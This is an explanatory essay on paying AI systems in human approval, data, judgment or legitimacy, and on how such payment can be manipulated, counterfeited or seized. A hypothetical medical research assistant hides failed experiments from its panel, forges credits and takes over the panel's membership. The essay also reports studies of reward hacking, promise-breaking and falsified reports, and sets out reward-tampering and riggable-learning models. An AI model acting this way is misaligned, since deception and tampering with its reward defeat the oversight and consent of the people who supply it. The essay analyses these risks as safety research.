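# How an AI paid in human approval, data, judgment or legitimacy could fake, manipulate or seize its payment

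## What it means to pay an AI in goods that only humans can supply

Paying an AI in human-supplied goods means rewarding it with something only people can provide, so that it has a reason to keep serving them. The goods usually proposed are approval, data, judgment and legitimacy. These schemes are part of AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. They work only as long as the AI has no easier way to get the reward than doing the job.

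Suppose an AI research assistant at a medical institute reads the literature, analyses results and writes reports. A panel of people reads each report and votes on it, and whenever the panel approves one, a program adds one credit to the assistant's account. If the assistant works for credits much as a salesperson works for commission, it has a reason to write reports that the panel will like. If the institute turns from cancer to malaria next year, nobody has to rebuild the assistant, because it will write malaria reports once the panel starts approving them.

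The panel's approval is the good that only humans can supply, and a credit is a token meant to record that approval. The assistant earns approval when it gets it by doing what the panel would want if it knew the facts and had thought carefully. A credit can appear in the account without any approval behind it, and a panel can approve a report that it would have rejected had it known more.

Approval is a favourable response, such as a diner's good review of a restaurant. Data here means facts from people's own lives and minds, such as a household's census answers. Judgment is a person's considered answer to a question, favourable or not, so a driving examiner supplies it whether the learner passes or fails. Legitimacy is the standing that people give a decision or an office by consenting to it. A fairly elected mayor has legitimacy that a usurper would lack even with the same office and staff.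 The institute could pay its assistant in any of these goods, for example with patients' diary entries, specialists' verdicts on which of two hypotheses looks stronger, or a vote by residents to allow a trial in their town.

Developers can try to build an AI that already wants the right things, as a parent wants to look after a child, or they can pay it to help, as a customer pays a cook. Writers on AI have used "alignment" for both arrangements, though some object that an AI which helps only for pay is a misaligned AI (one whose goals are not those its developers intended) with a good reason to behave. Payment is less demanding for developers. To build an AI that shares human values, they would have to get those values very nearly right, since a powerful optimiser can turn a small error in its goal into a large loss. A paid AI can have quite alien goals so long as cooperation serves them.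 Payment also lets people change their minds, because an AI that needs fresh approval every week has to follow what they want now, including wishes that its designers never foresaw.

The usual objection is that an AI far more capable than any person might have as little reason to bargain with people as people have to bargain with farm animals. Defenders of trade answer that farm animals cannot sign contracts or go to court, and that retired people keep their savings although younger people could easily overpower them. This reply is fair up to a point, but courts and voters of their own species protect retired people, and a very capable AI might not need courts or voters.

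### A training signal or a wage

The word "payment" covers two different mechanisms. One of them is already in daily use.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives numerical rewards. A training algorithm adjusts the program's internal settings to make actions followed by high rewards more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies this to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. People are too slow and too expensive to rate every answer used in training, so the developers train another model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the standard formula, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), which is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when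 A leads by two points. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

None of this requires the language model to want a high score. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of an agent rewarded for picking up litter. The reward strengthens whatever routines for spotting, seeking and binning litter were running when it arrived, rather than giving the agent information about how good a tidy street is. The essay says that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Those grooves may not match what the trainers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier case of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand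 end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to look for coins.

A wage, by contrast, goes to a finished system that has goals of some sort and acts in order to obtain the good. Proposals for deals with AIs assume this kind of payment, but they need not assume that the AI feels anything. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* suggests a behavioural test, under which an AI "wants" whatever would meaningfully change its behaviour if it got it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* requires only that a trading partner behave better when people make the offer than when they do not, and that it respond to whether they keep their word. An inconsistent chatbot might meet both conditions, while a calculator meets neither.

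RLHF fits the training-signal sense, but a model could come out of training wanting the signal itself. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines a classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward on its current task. The essay adds related motives, such as wanting each single action reinforced or wanting to be deployed by developers, and argues that training could plausibly produce any of them because they are simple goals that carry over well from one training task to another. Its author calls much of this speculation. Some evidence comes from a 2026 post on the Redwood Research blog, in which Alex Mallen, Aghyad Deeb and Ryan Greenblatt wrote that models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appear to reward-hack, or exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, because this raises their score. If so, the strong claim that trained agents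 will not come to value reward for its own sake looks less safe, although a model might also chase a score only to avoid retraining. Such a model would stop caring about the score once it had another way to stay as it is.

The approval panel's credits can serve as a training signal or as a wage, and a designer has to know which. If the credits feed a training algorithm, they shape the assistant during training, but new credits have no effect once training stops. If the assistant works for credits as a wage, they can still influence it after training, but only because training produced an assistant that cares about credits. No one yet knows how to produce that preference reliably.

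### From trade to deals

The idea of paying an AI a wage began as a more general idea about trade. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, works it out as a game between humanity and a misaligned AI of roughly human ability. If both sides attack, each ends up with 1,000 units of value. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000.

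They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already can. An AI could then repeatedly trade vaccine designs for computing time. In the model, each exchange gives each side 3 units, and the game continues until one side attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side's total passes 5,000, which is more than it would gain from a successful surprise attack.

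Salib and Goldstein's calculation leaves out discounting, the habit of valuing later gains less than present ones. They say that including it would generally only raise the number of exchanges needed, but for many agents no number would be enough. If each exchange is worth a fraction d of the one before, the total can never exceed 3/(1 − d), which passes 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. Mutual attack also remains stable in the enlarged game, because a side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this but argue that the large gains from trade would pull both sides towards peace.

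Some writers on machine incentives give designers the opposite advice, which is to make an AI discount future rewards steeply so that it does not annoy people now to gain much more approval later. The two pieces of advice conflict when a seizure brings its reward at once, as it does in the model. When a seizure would take years of preparation, an impatient AI might be safer.

Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to become better than people at every task that AIs value, so they rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to hire someone who is worse at a task than you are. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. She hires the accountant because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI devoted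 to finding prime numbers might hire people to maintain its servers, because any chip-hours it spent steering a repair robot couldn't be used to find primes.

This holds only if the AI's scarcest resource is one that people do not use up. People do not consume computer chips, but they do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to take the power supply and let people starve. Unlike a human employer, an AI that can copy itself may also be able to use a human worker's share of land and electricity to make another copy. Once that copy produces more than the worker, hiring the worker is a loss.

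The appeal of paying an AI in human-supplied goods is that people still have something to trade however capable the AI becomes. If it wants something that counts only when a person gives it, it cannot make that thing itself. Salib and Goldstein speculate, in a single sentence, that AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer, for its own sake, that humans perform certain tasks.

More recent proposals are for bargains with particular AIs, which would be paid mostly in ordinary currency. They assume that an AI with unwelcome goals currently does best by hiding them. The essay *Agenda*, a plan for the institutions that such trade would need, gives the example of an AI persona that enjoys swearing at users. Today it would keep quiet about this and swear when it could get away with it. If it had an offer it could trust, it could admit the habit and cooperate with its developers' safety measures,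 and in return write some profanity-laden blog posts for willing readers.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (June 2025) considers a more serious case, in which AIs deliberately work against their developers while appearing to cooperate, but are too weak to have more than about a 1% chance of securing significant control of the future. The developers would ask such an AI to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and point out security holes. In exchange, they would donate money to a foundation whose trustees act for the AI. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. According to the essay, a powerful AI with an unlimited appetite for resources would ignore the offer and try to take over.

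A deal can also fail because the two sides don't trust each other or have nothing worth exchanging. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats a deal's value as roughly the product of four things: what the AI gains, what the people gain, how far the AI can trust the people, and how far they can trust the AI. If any of these is zero, the deal fails. Reward-seekers look like promising partners on this account, since *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* notes that developers could easily give a high score to an AI that wanted one. But *A taxonomy of barriers* points out that if a good takes almost no effort or sacrifice to provide, it may be wrong to withhold it, and developers who provide it unconditionally have nothing left to bargain with.

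Researchers have tried paying an AI at least once. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, would stop lying to experimenters if it could object openly to tasks it did not want to do. In some versions, an objection came with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice. Claude accepted the deals it was offered more than 75% of the time, and the experimenters did pay. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to bring its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. That is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to pay AIs in human attention rather than cash. However, this was one experiment on a 2024 model, and it cannot show whether Claude valued being heard or had merely learned to pick the option that looks honest.

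Offers can also backfire. Transformer describes a hypothetical developer who promises $5,000 for every verifiable piece of evidence that an AI has schemed in the past. An AI might take this as a reason to scheme, save the evidence and sell it.

### Manipulating, counterfeiting and seizing the payment

Payment in human-supplied goods can go wrong in comparable ways, and the approval panel is simple enough to show how.

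Manipulation means getting a real response from a real supplier by deceiving, pressuring or changing that person. For example, the assistant leaves a failed experiment out of its report, and the panel votes in favour without knowing about it.

An AI counterfeits its payment when it produces a token, or an imitation of the good, and no person has supplied the good itself. For example, an assistant might get into the accounts overnight and give itself forty credits for reports that nobody has opened.

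Seizing the payment means taking control of the channel, people or institutions that issue it. For example, the assistant gains a say over who sits on the panel, and members who vote against it then lose their seats.

Contract law offers little help against seizure. A court can make a buyer pay for a vaccine, but Salib and Goldstein concede that neither side can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the courts. Similarly, a rule that the assistant must respect the panel's independence binds the assistant only while somebody it doesn't control can enforce the rule.

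If the assistant's credits are a training signal, manipulation can grow without any intent to cheat, because the algorithm strengthens whatever behavior came before a credit. When a report happens to omit a failed experiment and wins approval for that reason, the next omission becomes more likely. If the credits are a wage, the assistant has a motive to manipulate from the start, and it may behave impeccably until it finds an easier way to get them.

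## Stating what the good is and which part of it needs a human

Suppose the approval panel falls behind with its reading. The director of the institute trains a model on the panel's past votes, finds that it predicts 19 out of 20 verdicts correctly, and lets it approve the routine reports. The assistant keeps receiving credits. If the institute's only rule is that the assistant works for "human approval", nobody can tell whether anyone has counterfeited anything. The director can argue that the model's approval is indirectly human because the model learned from people. Reward models do the same job in RLHF.

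The vague rule also allows other substitutes. "Human approval" might mean a click from one tired member, or a vote by a panel that read only the summary. Both are easier to get than a considered vote on the whole report. The institute therefore has to write down what it is paying and why a person has to supply it. The reason is harder to write, and the verdict on the director's model depends on it.

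### Why ask people at all

Developers seldom explain what gives weight to the opinions of annotators, the people who rate answers for RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible explanations: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators answer as they think the developers would in the many cases the developers have no time to judge, and the developers are free to overrule them. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and one of their tests for prospective annotators was whether the annotators agreed with them at least 75% of the time.

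Annotators provide evidence when they know something the developers don't, so ignoring them would be irrational. They may know a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or what their community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. Developers should ask pharmacists about the dose, but they can ask a cross-section of the public about the word, since that takes no special expertise.

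Authority depends on who the annotators are. A ballot counts because the voter is on the electoral roll, even if her reasons are poor, and it gives officials a reason to act whether or not it changes their minds. Coyne finds it implausible that a single annotator has this kind of authority. A group might gain some if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developers have agreed to be bound by its decisions. Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature".

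One objection is that annotators cannot have authority over the people who hire them, write their questions and count their answers. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. That is a fair answer for developers who don't interfere either, but he concedes that developers seldom explicitly agree to be bound.

The director's model looks different under each account. If the panel was there to extend her judgment, it was already a substitute for her, and a program that predicted her views better than the panel did would be an improvement.

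If the panel was there to provide evidence, replacing it with an accurate machine may also be harmless. Coyne cites early studies in which training on AI ratings did about as well on benchmarks as training on human ones, or better, at much lower cost. But a model of a community's opinions becomes outdated when those opinions change, so someone has to keep asking real people. And a model that is wrong about one past report in 20 may be wrong far more often about reports from an assistant that has learned where the model makes mistakes.

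If the panel had authority, even a perfectly accurate model can't replace it. A pollster who forecast every election correctly would still not have elected anybody. If the residents of a town have a right to decide whether a drug trial takes place there, replacing their vote with a program's prediction denies them that right and fakes their consent, even if the prediction is always correct.

If people sell an AI their judgment only as evidence, they cannot count on always having something to sell, because a machine may one day supply better judgment. No machine can outcompete people at being the ones entitled to decide, but that entitlement protects them only if the AI, or somebody able to restrain it, cares whether they made the decision.

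Developers can combine some of the accounts, but not extension and authority. The institute, for example, cannot present its panel as the voice of patients and also drop members who disagree with the director. Coyne warns that developers who do this sort of thing may appear to have handed over responsibility for a system's harms when they have kept most of the control. Evidence and authority are easier to combine, as in a jury, whose verdict people accept partly because jurors tend to get things right and partly because they were chosen by lottery.

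The choice also affects what a five-to-four vote means. If the panel is answering a question of fact, the split is a sign that the majority may be wrong. If the panel is there to report what the public thinks, the split is the finding, and reporting only "yes" loses information. If the panel has the authority to decide, five votes may settle the matter, although Coyne notes that majority rule needs to be justified.

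His main advice is to break a rating into separate questions and ask each in the way that suits it. He would leave a chatbot's tone largely to its developers and let a representative body decide whether the chatbot takes sides in political controversies. The part that needs a human can be quite small. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public choose the principles and a model applies them to individual answers. The model does nearly all the rating, but the principles still have to come from the public.

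### The four goods compared

None of the accounts covers all four goods. Approval and judgment can serve any of the three purposes, data nearly always serves as evidence, and legitimacy concerns authority.

| Good | Token | What makes it genuine | Would an indistinguishable copy do the same job? | Who is harmed if someone copies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A rating, vote or credit | A person responded favourably to this piece of work, knowing what was in it | Yes, if it only has to match what the developers would like; no, if it is a decision | Suppliers who lose their say, and people who believe that somebody looked at the work |
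| Data | A diary entry, census return or survey answer | The facts came from the life or mind that they describe | Rarely: it could help to test software, but it brings no news of the person | Researchers who rely on it, and patients whose treatment depends on their results |
| Judgment | A verdict, score or written answer | A competent person considered the question and reached an independent answer | Often, if the question has a right answer and the copy is as accurate; no, if the person has a right to decide | Anyone who acts on a wrong answer, or who had a right to a human hearing |
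| Legitimacy | A signature, ballot or consent form | The people entitled to decide agreed freely and knew what they were agreeing to | Never | Everyone bound by a decision that they had no part in |

The entry for data is strict because a forgery can be indistinguishable from real data in general and still be wrong about the person it describes. A forged diary entry, for example, can match real ones in length, style and typical symptoms, and so pass every statistical test, even though the patient spent that day in hospital. Machine-written answers passed off as human ones raise the same problem on a large scale.

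### Whether the AI wants the token or the genuine good

People can use a good definition to identify genuine approval, but the definition does not make the AI care about earning it. An assistant that wants a high number in its account will be content with forty credits that it gave itself. An assistant that wants the panel's votes will not be content with those credits, but it may be happy with votes it won by leaving out a failed experiment. An assistant that wants votes the panel would still cast if it knew everything gains nothing from either trick.

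People differ in the same way, as Adam Smith observed in the eighteenth century in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. He thought people want to be approved of and also have "a desire of being what ought to be approved of". In his view, a sensible man gets no satisfaction from praise for something he did not do, because the praise is really for another person. But Smith also described a liar who entertains the company with adventures he never had, and who enjoys their admiration because he sees himself through their eyes. The liar wants a real response from real people, and he gets it by deceiving them.

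Smith's wise man does what is praiseworthy even if nobody will ever praise him for it. That is admirable in a person, but approval would not work as payment for an AI like this. It would keep doing what it thought praiseworthy even after the panel voted against it, so the panel could not use approval to correct it if its idea of praiseworthiness was wrong. A payment scheme needs an AI that wants actual approval and also wants to deserve it. Approval Reward, a proposal to give AIs something like the human drive for approval, is meant to create roughly this desire.

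An AI may also have more than one token to want. Redwood Research separates the reward number in a log file from the reward that the training algorithm uses, because an AI could raise the first without changing the second. In the institute, the credits on the assistant's statement and the figures that the training program reads might be in different databases, so a designer who protects only the statement would leave the training figures exposed.

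Developers know very little about which of these things current models want, if they want any of them, and asking the models doesn't settle it. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes offering payments to Claude Opus 4.6. In one of two attempts the model refused to choose, and in the other it reluctantly picked a charity donation, but it generally denied having preferences of its own. A summary of its reasoning included the remark that it was not "a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up". The author took this as a hint that the model regarded such a want as unwelcome, which would give it a reason to deny having it.

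Behaviour is better evidence. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, to see whether its behaviour changed too. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other learned the reverse. What the grader rewarded had to conflict with what the leadership wanted, because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may assume that everyone else wants the same thing.

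Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The late version's rate was similarly high before it had read any of the documents, so the striking change was the drop to 9%. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

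This is good evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it thought would score well. It does not show whether a fake would satisfy the model, because the recorded score always matched the grader's real verdict. A model that wanted the recorded score itself would have had the same reason to break its promise as one that wanted to please the grader, or one that wanted high scores only to avoid retraining. The results also come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. In similar tests, some models recognised that they were being tested. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its apparent loyalty to users was a way of trying to score well.

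A more direct test would offer the assistant a choice between a credit with no vote behind it and a vote that brings no credit. The "honest tests" in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* come close to this. Developers put an AI in an isolated environment, truthfully tell it that it controls its own training there, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. In theory, an AI that cares only about its current reward would do so, even if it lost any chance of being put to work afterwards.

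The test works only if the AI believes the offer. It may suspect that the developers will retrain it as soon as it misbehaves. If they do, it may just learn that such offers are traps. Leaving the number alone would not prove much either, because, as Redwood Research points out, an AI that mainly wants to be deployed could do so to look trustworthy.

The same model may want different things in different settings. In 2026 Redwood Research judged that current AIs' pursuit of high scores was still somewhat incoherent. A model might attend to people in conversation and to the grader when it writes code. If every credit so far has followed a real vote, we cannot tell from the model's training record whether it wants the votes or the credits. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue from this ambiguity that advanced agents would try to take control of their reward.

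With so little evidence, a designer can assume whatever is most convenient. They might assume, for example, that the assistant wants real approval, so guarding the credits seems unnecessary. If that is wrong, the assistant could lose interest in the panel as soon as a bug in the accounts lets it get credits without the panel's approval.

The assistant may want more than a number, although it is just as convenient to assume that it doesn't, since a number is easy to provide. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* recommends granting easily satisfied wants in some circumstances, but warns that this may not be enough. If such wants make up 90% of an AI's motivation and ambitious, hostile ones make up the other 10%, the hostile wants will drive its behavior once the others are satisfied, although the AI would still have a strong reason not to get caught. It is safer to protect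 the tokens as though the AI would accept a fake, and to keep other safeguards in case it wants something the institute cannot give.

### Writing the specification

A first attempt for the medical institute might read:

> We reward the research assistant with human approval. It earns one credit for every report that the panel approves. The panel should consist of qualified people and represent the views of patients.

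This requirement allows the director's model, the tired click and the vote on a summary. It calls for qualified people, which suggests that their judgments are needed as evidence, and for representatives of patients, which suggests that they are needed either as evidence of patients' views or for their authority to decide. Panel members would not know whether they were checking the statistics, guessing what most patients think or making a decision. The institute would not know what to do if the account held more credits than the votes the panel had cast.

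A better version settles these points:

> We pay the assistant in decisions by a panel of nine patients, drawn by lot each year. The panel decides whether a line of research is worth continuing, and we have agreed to follow its decision, so no prediction of its vote, however accurate, can replace the vote. Before voting, members read the report and a list of every experiment, including the failures, taken from laboratory records the assistant cannot edit. Software may check the statistics and house style, where we need only correct answers, but passing those checks earns no credit. Each credit records one majority vote in favour. If the credits and the signed votes disagree, the votes stand. If the panel later learns something important that it should have known, it votes again, and the earlier credit lapses. We do not know whether the assistant wants credits, votes or deserved votes, so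 we protect the credits against forgery and the members against deception.

The promise to follow the panel's decision is the hardest part, and the director may not want to make it. If she intends to overrule the patients whenever she disagrees with them, she should write that the panel's job is to apply her own standards. In that case, a program that applies those standards more accurately would do just as well.

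## Finding where the AI can influence its own payment

The medical institute has promised to protect the assistant's credits against forgery and the panel against deception, so it needs to know where either could happen. Before the assistant receives a credit, a records system logs its experiments, the nine patients on the panel read about them and vote, somebody counts the votes, and a program updates the account. If the institute guards only the account, the assistant can still mislead the patients.

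*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) traces steps like these on a causal influence diagram, which shows an agent's choices and everything they can affect on the way to its reward. "Reward process" is the paper's term for the whole chain that produces the reward, including sensors, software and people's feedback.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

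In the diagram, squares represent the agent's decisions. Diamonds (utility nodes) represent what the agent is trying to maximise, which here is its reward. Circles (chance nodes) represent everything else that matters, such as the result of an experiment or the mood of a voter. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

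An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and would get more reward by doing so. On the diagram, this requires a directed path (a chain of arrows that all point forwards) from a decision through that thing to a reward. If no such path exists, the agent has nothing to gain by influencing that thing.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that chooses posts for a social media user and gets a reward for every click. Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The system may therefore gain by changing those opinions, for instance by making the user more emotional and so easier to predict. The user's earlier opinions also affect clicks, but the causal diagram has no arrow from the posts to them, since a post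 cannot change the past, so the system has no reason to try to influence them.

Some things affect the reward only through the agent's own later decisions. The agent's only reason to influence them is to learn more from them. The research assistant might recalibrate a thermometer because accurate readings help it choose the next experiment. It would gain nothing by making the thermometer read high unless the panel also saw the readings.

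A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal, but it cannot prove that one is present. An arrow from the report's typeface to the panel's votes means only that the typeface could affect the votes, and the members may ignore it. Everitt and Carey's group proved a precise version of this for problems with a single decision. They showed that an incentive to control something requires a path, and that whenever a path exists, at least one set of numbers would create the incentive. Somebody still has to find out whether the real numbers create it.

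The method also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. The institute's diagram will contain one path for leaving out a failed experiment and another for bribing nine patients, but it won't show which is more tempting. A path also doesn't show what a particular model is trying to do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an agent's intentions, which are its reasons for behaving as it did, from incentives of this kind, which depend on whether the best available behaviour would benefit from control.

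The most serious limit is that designers must know which arrows to draw. Some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could perhaps use it to set its own score. Few designers would have drawn an arrow from the jump button to the scoring program. Similarly, a designer's conclusion that the assistant cannot affect the accounts is only as reliable as the designer's knowledge of those accounts.

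### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter's group explain tampering with a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares like a small chessboard. The agent moves one square at a time and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its designers want diamonds in a marked goal area and want rocks kept out. At each step the agent receives

reward = (number of diamonds in the goal area) − (number of rocks in the goal area).

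Two diamonds and one rock bring a reward of 1 at every step while they stay there. The agent maximises its total reward over all the steps, so it does best to deliver diamonds quickly. Its moves can affect the reward only by changing the positions of the objects, which the designers want it to influence.

The second version puts the reward formula inside the world, where the agent can reach it. The formula becomes

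reward = d × (number of diamonds in the goal area) + r × (number of rocks in the goal area),

where d and r can each be +1 or −1. The designers want d to be +1 and r to be −1. By mistake, the agent starts with a formula that rewards rocks instead of diamonds. A user stands on one square and sets both numbers correctly if the agent visits. Two other squares hold the numbers themselves, and when the agent steps on one of them, that number changes sign.

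Suppose one diamond and one rock are within reach. If the agent visits the user and then delivers the diamond, it gets 1 per step. If it avoids the user and delivers the rock, it also gets 1 per step, under a formula nobody wanted. Its best plan is to avoid the user, step on the square for d so that both numbers are +1, and deliver both objects. It then gets 2 per step for a result that the designers' formula would value at 1 − 1 = 0.

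In the diagram for this version, an extra path runs from the agent's moves through the two numbers to its later rewards. The designers hoped that the agent would not walk around the user or step on the squares that hold the numbers. An agent that walks around the user alters nothing, but Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering too.

In the third version, the agent can't tamper with the reward formula, but it can tamper with the information the formula uses. The agent has a camera that shows only four squares at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds the camera last showed in the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain square, as if it had taped a small picture to the lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling the view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

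Here the agent and the reward formula share a camera, so tampering with it also spoils the agent's own view. This gives the agent some reason not to tamper, since it may need to see where it is going. It loses that reason when it and the formula have separate sources of information. At the institute, where the assistant and the panel have separate sources, the assistant can hide a failed experiment from the panel and still use the result itself.

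### Tampering and gaming

Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into two types. In reward-function tampering, the agent influences the formula that computes its reward by breaking the conditions under which the designers expected that formula to match the one they intended. This includes feedback tampering, in which the agent influences how people train or update the formula. In input tampering, the agent changes the relationship between the facts and the information the formula receives, beyond the range the designers intended. A self-driving car does this if it exploits a fault in its GPS receiver so that it seems to have arrived. A robot that turns its head also changes what its camera sees, but this is within the intended range.

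These types describe where the tampering happens, while manipulating, counterfeiting and seizing describe what happens to the people who supply the good. One type of tampering can therefore involve more than one of those three.

| Type of tampering | Example at the institute | What the assistant is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-function tampering, directly on the formula | It changes the accounts program to add two credits for each vote | Counterfeiting |
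| Feedback tampering | It adds invented ratings to the data that trains a reward model | Counterfeiting |
| Feedback tampering | It wears down the people who give the ratings until they agree with it | Manipulating |
| Feedback tampering | It gains control over who gives the ratings | Seizing |
| Input tampering on people | It removes a failed experiment from the list that members read | Manipulating |
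| Input tampering on software | It sends forged ballots to the counting program | Counterfeiting |

An agent games its goal when it does something its designers didn't want but their rule rewards. The assistant would be gaming the institute's rule if it split one study into five thin reports and collected five credits. The members would know what they were reading and vote freely, and the account would be correct, so the mistake would be in giving credit per report.

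Many writers call both gaming and tampering "reward hacking", but Everitt and colleagues separate them because they need different fixes. A better rule would stop rewarding thin reports, but it wouldn't stop an assistant that can rewrite the rule or falsify its inputs. Making the system tamper-proof wouldn't fix a rule that rewards thin reports. The distinction is not perfectly clean, and Everitt and colleagues accept that input tampering is itself a kind of gaming, in which a false input makes the rule give the wrong reward.

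Their definition also depends on what the designers intended. Stepping on a square is tampering only because the designers treat that square as part of the reward formula, and a record of the agent's moves and rewards would not show this. Likewise, if the assistant phones a panel member the night before a vote, nobody can confidently call it tampering unless the institute has written down whether members are supposed to decide without such calls.

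### When the AI learns its goal from people as it works

So far the assistant has had a fixed goal, such as collecting credits. A designer might instead have it learn its goal from people while it is already acting on what it has learned. The assistant then has a reason to influence what people teach it.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal that parent names. The child will score 10 if its goal is to become a banker and 1 if it is to become a doctor, because banking is the easier goal to achieve. The child knows these scores and has beliefs about what each parent is likely to say.

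| What the parents will say | Chance of the banking goal if the child asks its mother | Chance if it asks its father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | 100% | 0% | Riggable |
| Each may say either, with all four combinations equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| They always agree, and both answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |

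When the answers are certain, the child expects 10 from asking its mother and 1 from asking its father, so it asks its mother. The child is choosing its own goal, though it appears to be seeking advice. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the goal it should expect, on average, to end up with, and unriggable otherwise.

An unriggable process can still give the agent some influence. If all four combinations are equally likely, the child expects 5.5 whichever parent it asks, so it can't push the average towards banking. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the child settles its career by choosing which parent to ask. In an uninfluenceable process, the right goal is already a fact about the world, and the agent's actions only help it learn that fact. For example, if the parents always agree, the child gets the same answer from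 either one. Commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), the researcher Ryan Carey guessed that "unriggable" roughly means the agent has no effect on average, while "uninfluenceable" means it has no effect in any single case.

An agent can exploit its reward process even when its actions don't change, on average, what it is rewarded for. In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards without swapping the sides. The chance that it will be rewarded if white wins is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

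A riggable process can even lead an agent to take an action that is worse under every goal it might end up with, because the action lets it choose the goal. Suppose the child loses one point by asking its mother, whichever career it ends up with. It still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point if it asks its father. But asking her lowers its score under both goals, from 10 to 9 for banking and from 1 to 0 for medicine.

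Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a gridworld version of the story, in which money lay to the north, a stethoscope lay to the south, and every move lowered the score by 0.1. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Until it asked, its goal was an even mixture of the two careers, so it went straight for the money. This scored 4.9 by the mixed goal but −0.1 by the medical goal, which either parent would have given it. These agents had only 36 possible situations to learn about and knew exactly how the parents would behave. The result shows that an agent can benefit from avoiding a lesson, but it is not evidence that current language models do so.

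Procedures that sound sensible can also be riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post that introduces the same paper, describes an AI that must find out whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom lies. Its instructions are to work out which guard is honest and, once it is sure, adopt that guard's answer as its goal. If death is easier to provide and the honest guard seems likely to say "cake", the AI does best to stop just short of certainty. A powerful AI might use the delay to take control of the guard and force the other answer.

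This is a problem for payment in human-supplied goods. Paying an assistant in approval was attractive partly because the assistant would adapt when people changed their minds. But Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. If the institute keeps its freedom to redirect the assistant next year, the assistant will have some reason to influence those directions.

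Making the learning process uninfluenceable would not be enough. A commenter on the blog post described an agent with the permanently fixed goal of making its human teacher smile. Nobody can rig the learning of that goal, because there is nothing left to learn, but the agent still has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. Similarly, an assistant that simply wants the panel's votes may have a goal that is safe from interference and still have an incentive to interfere with the panel.

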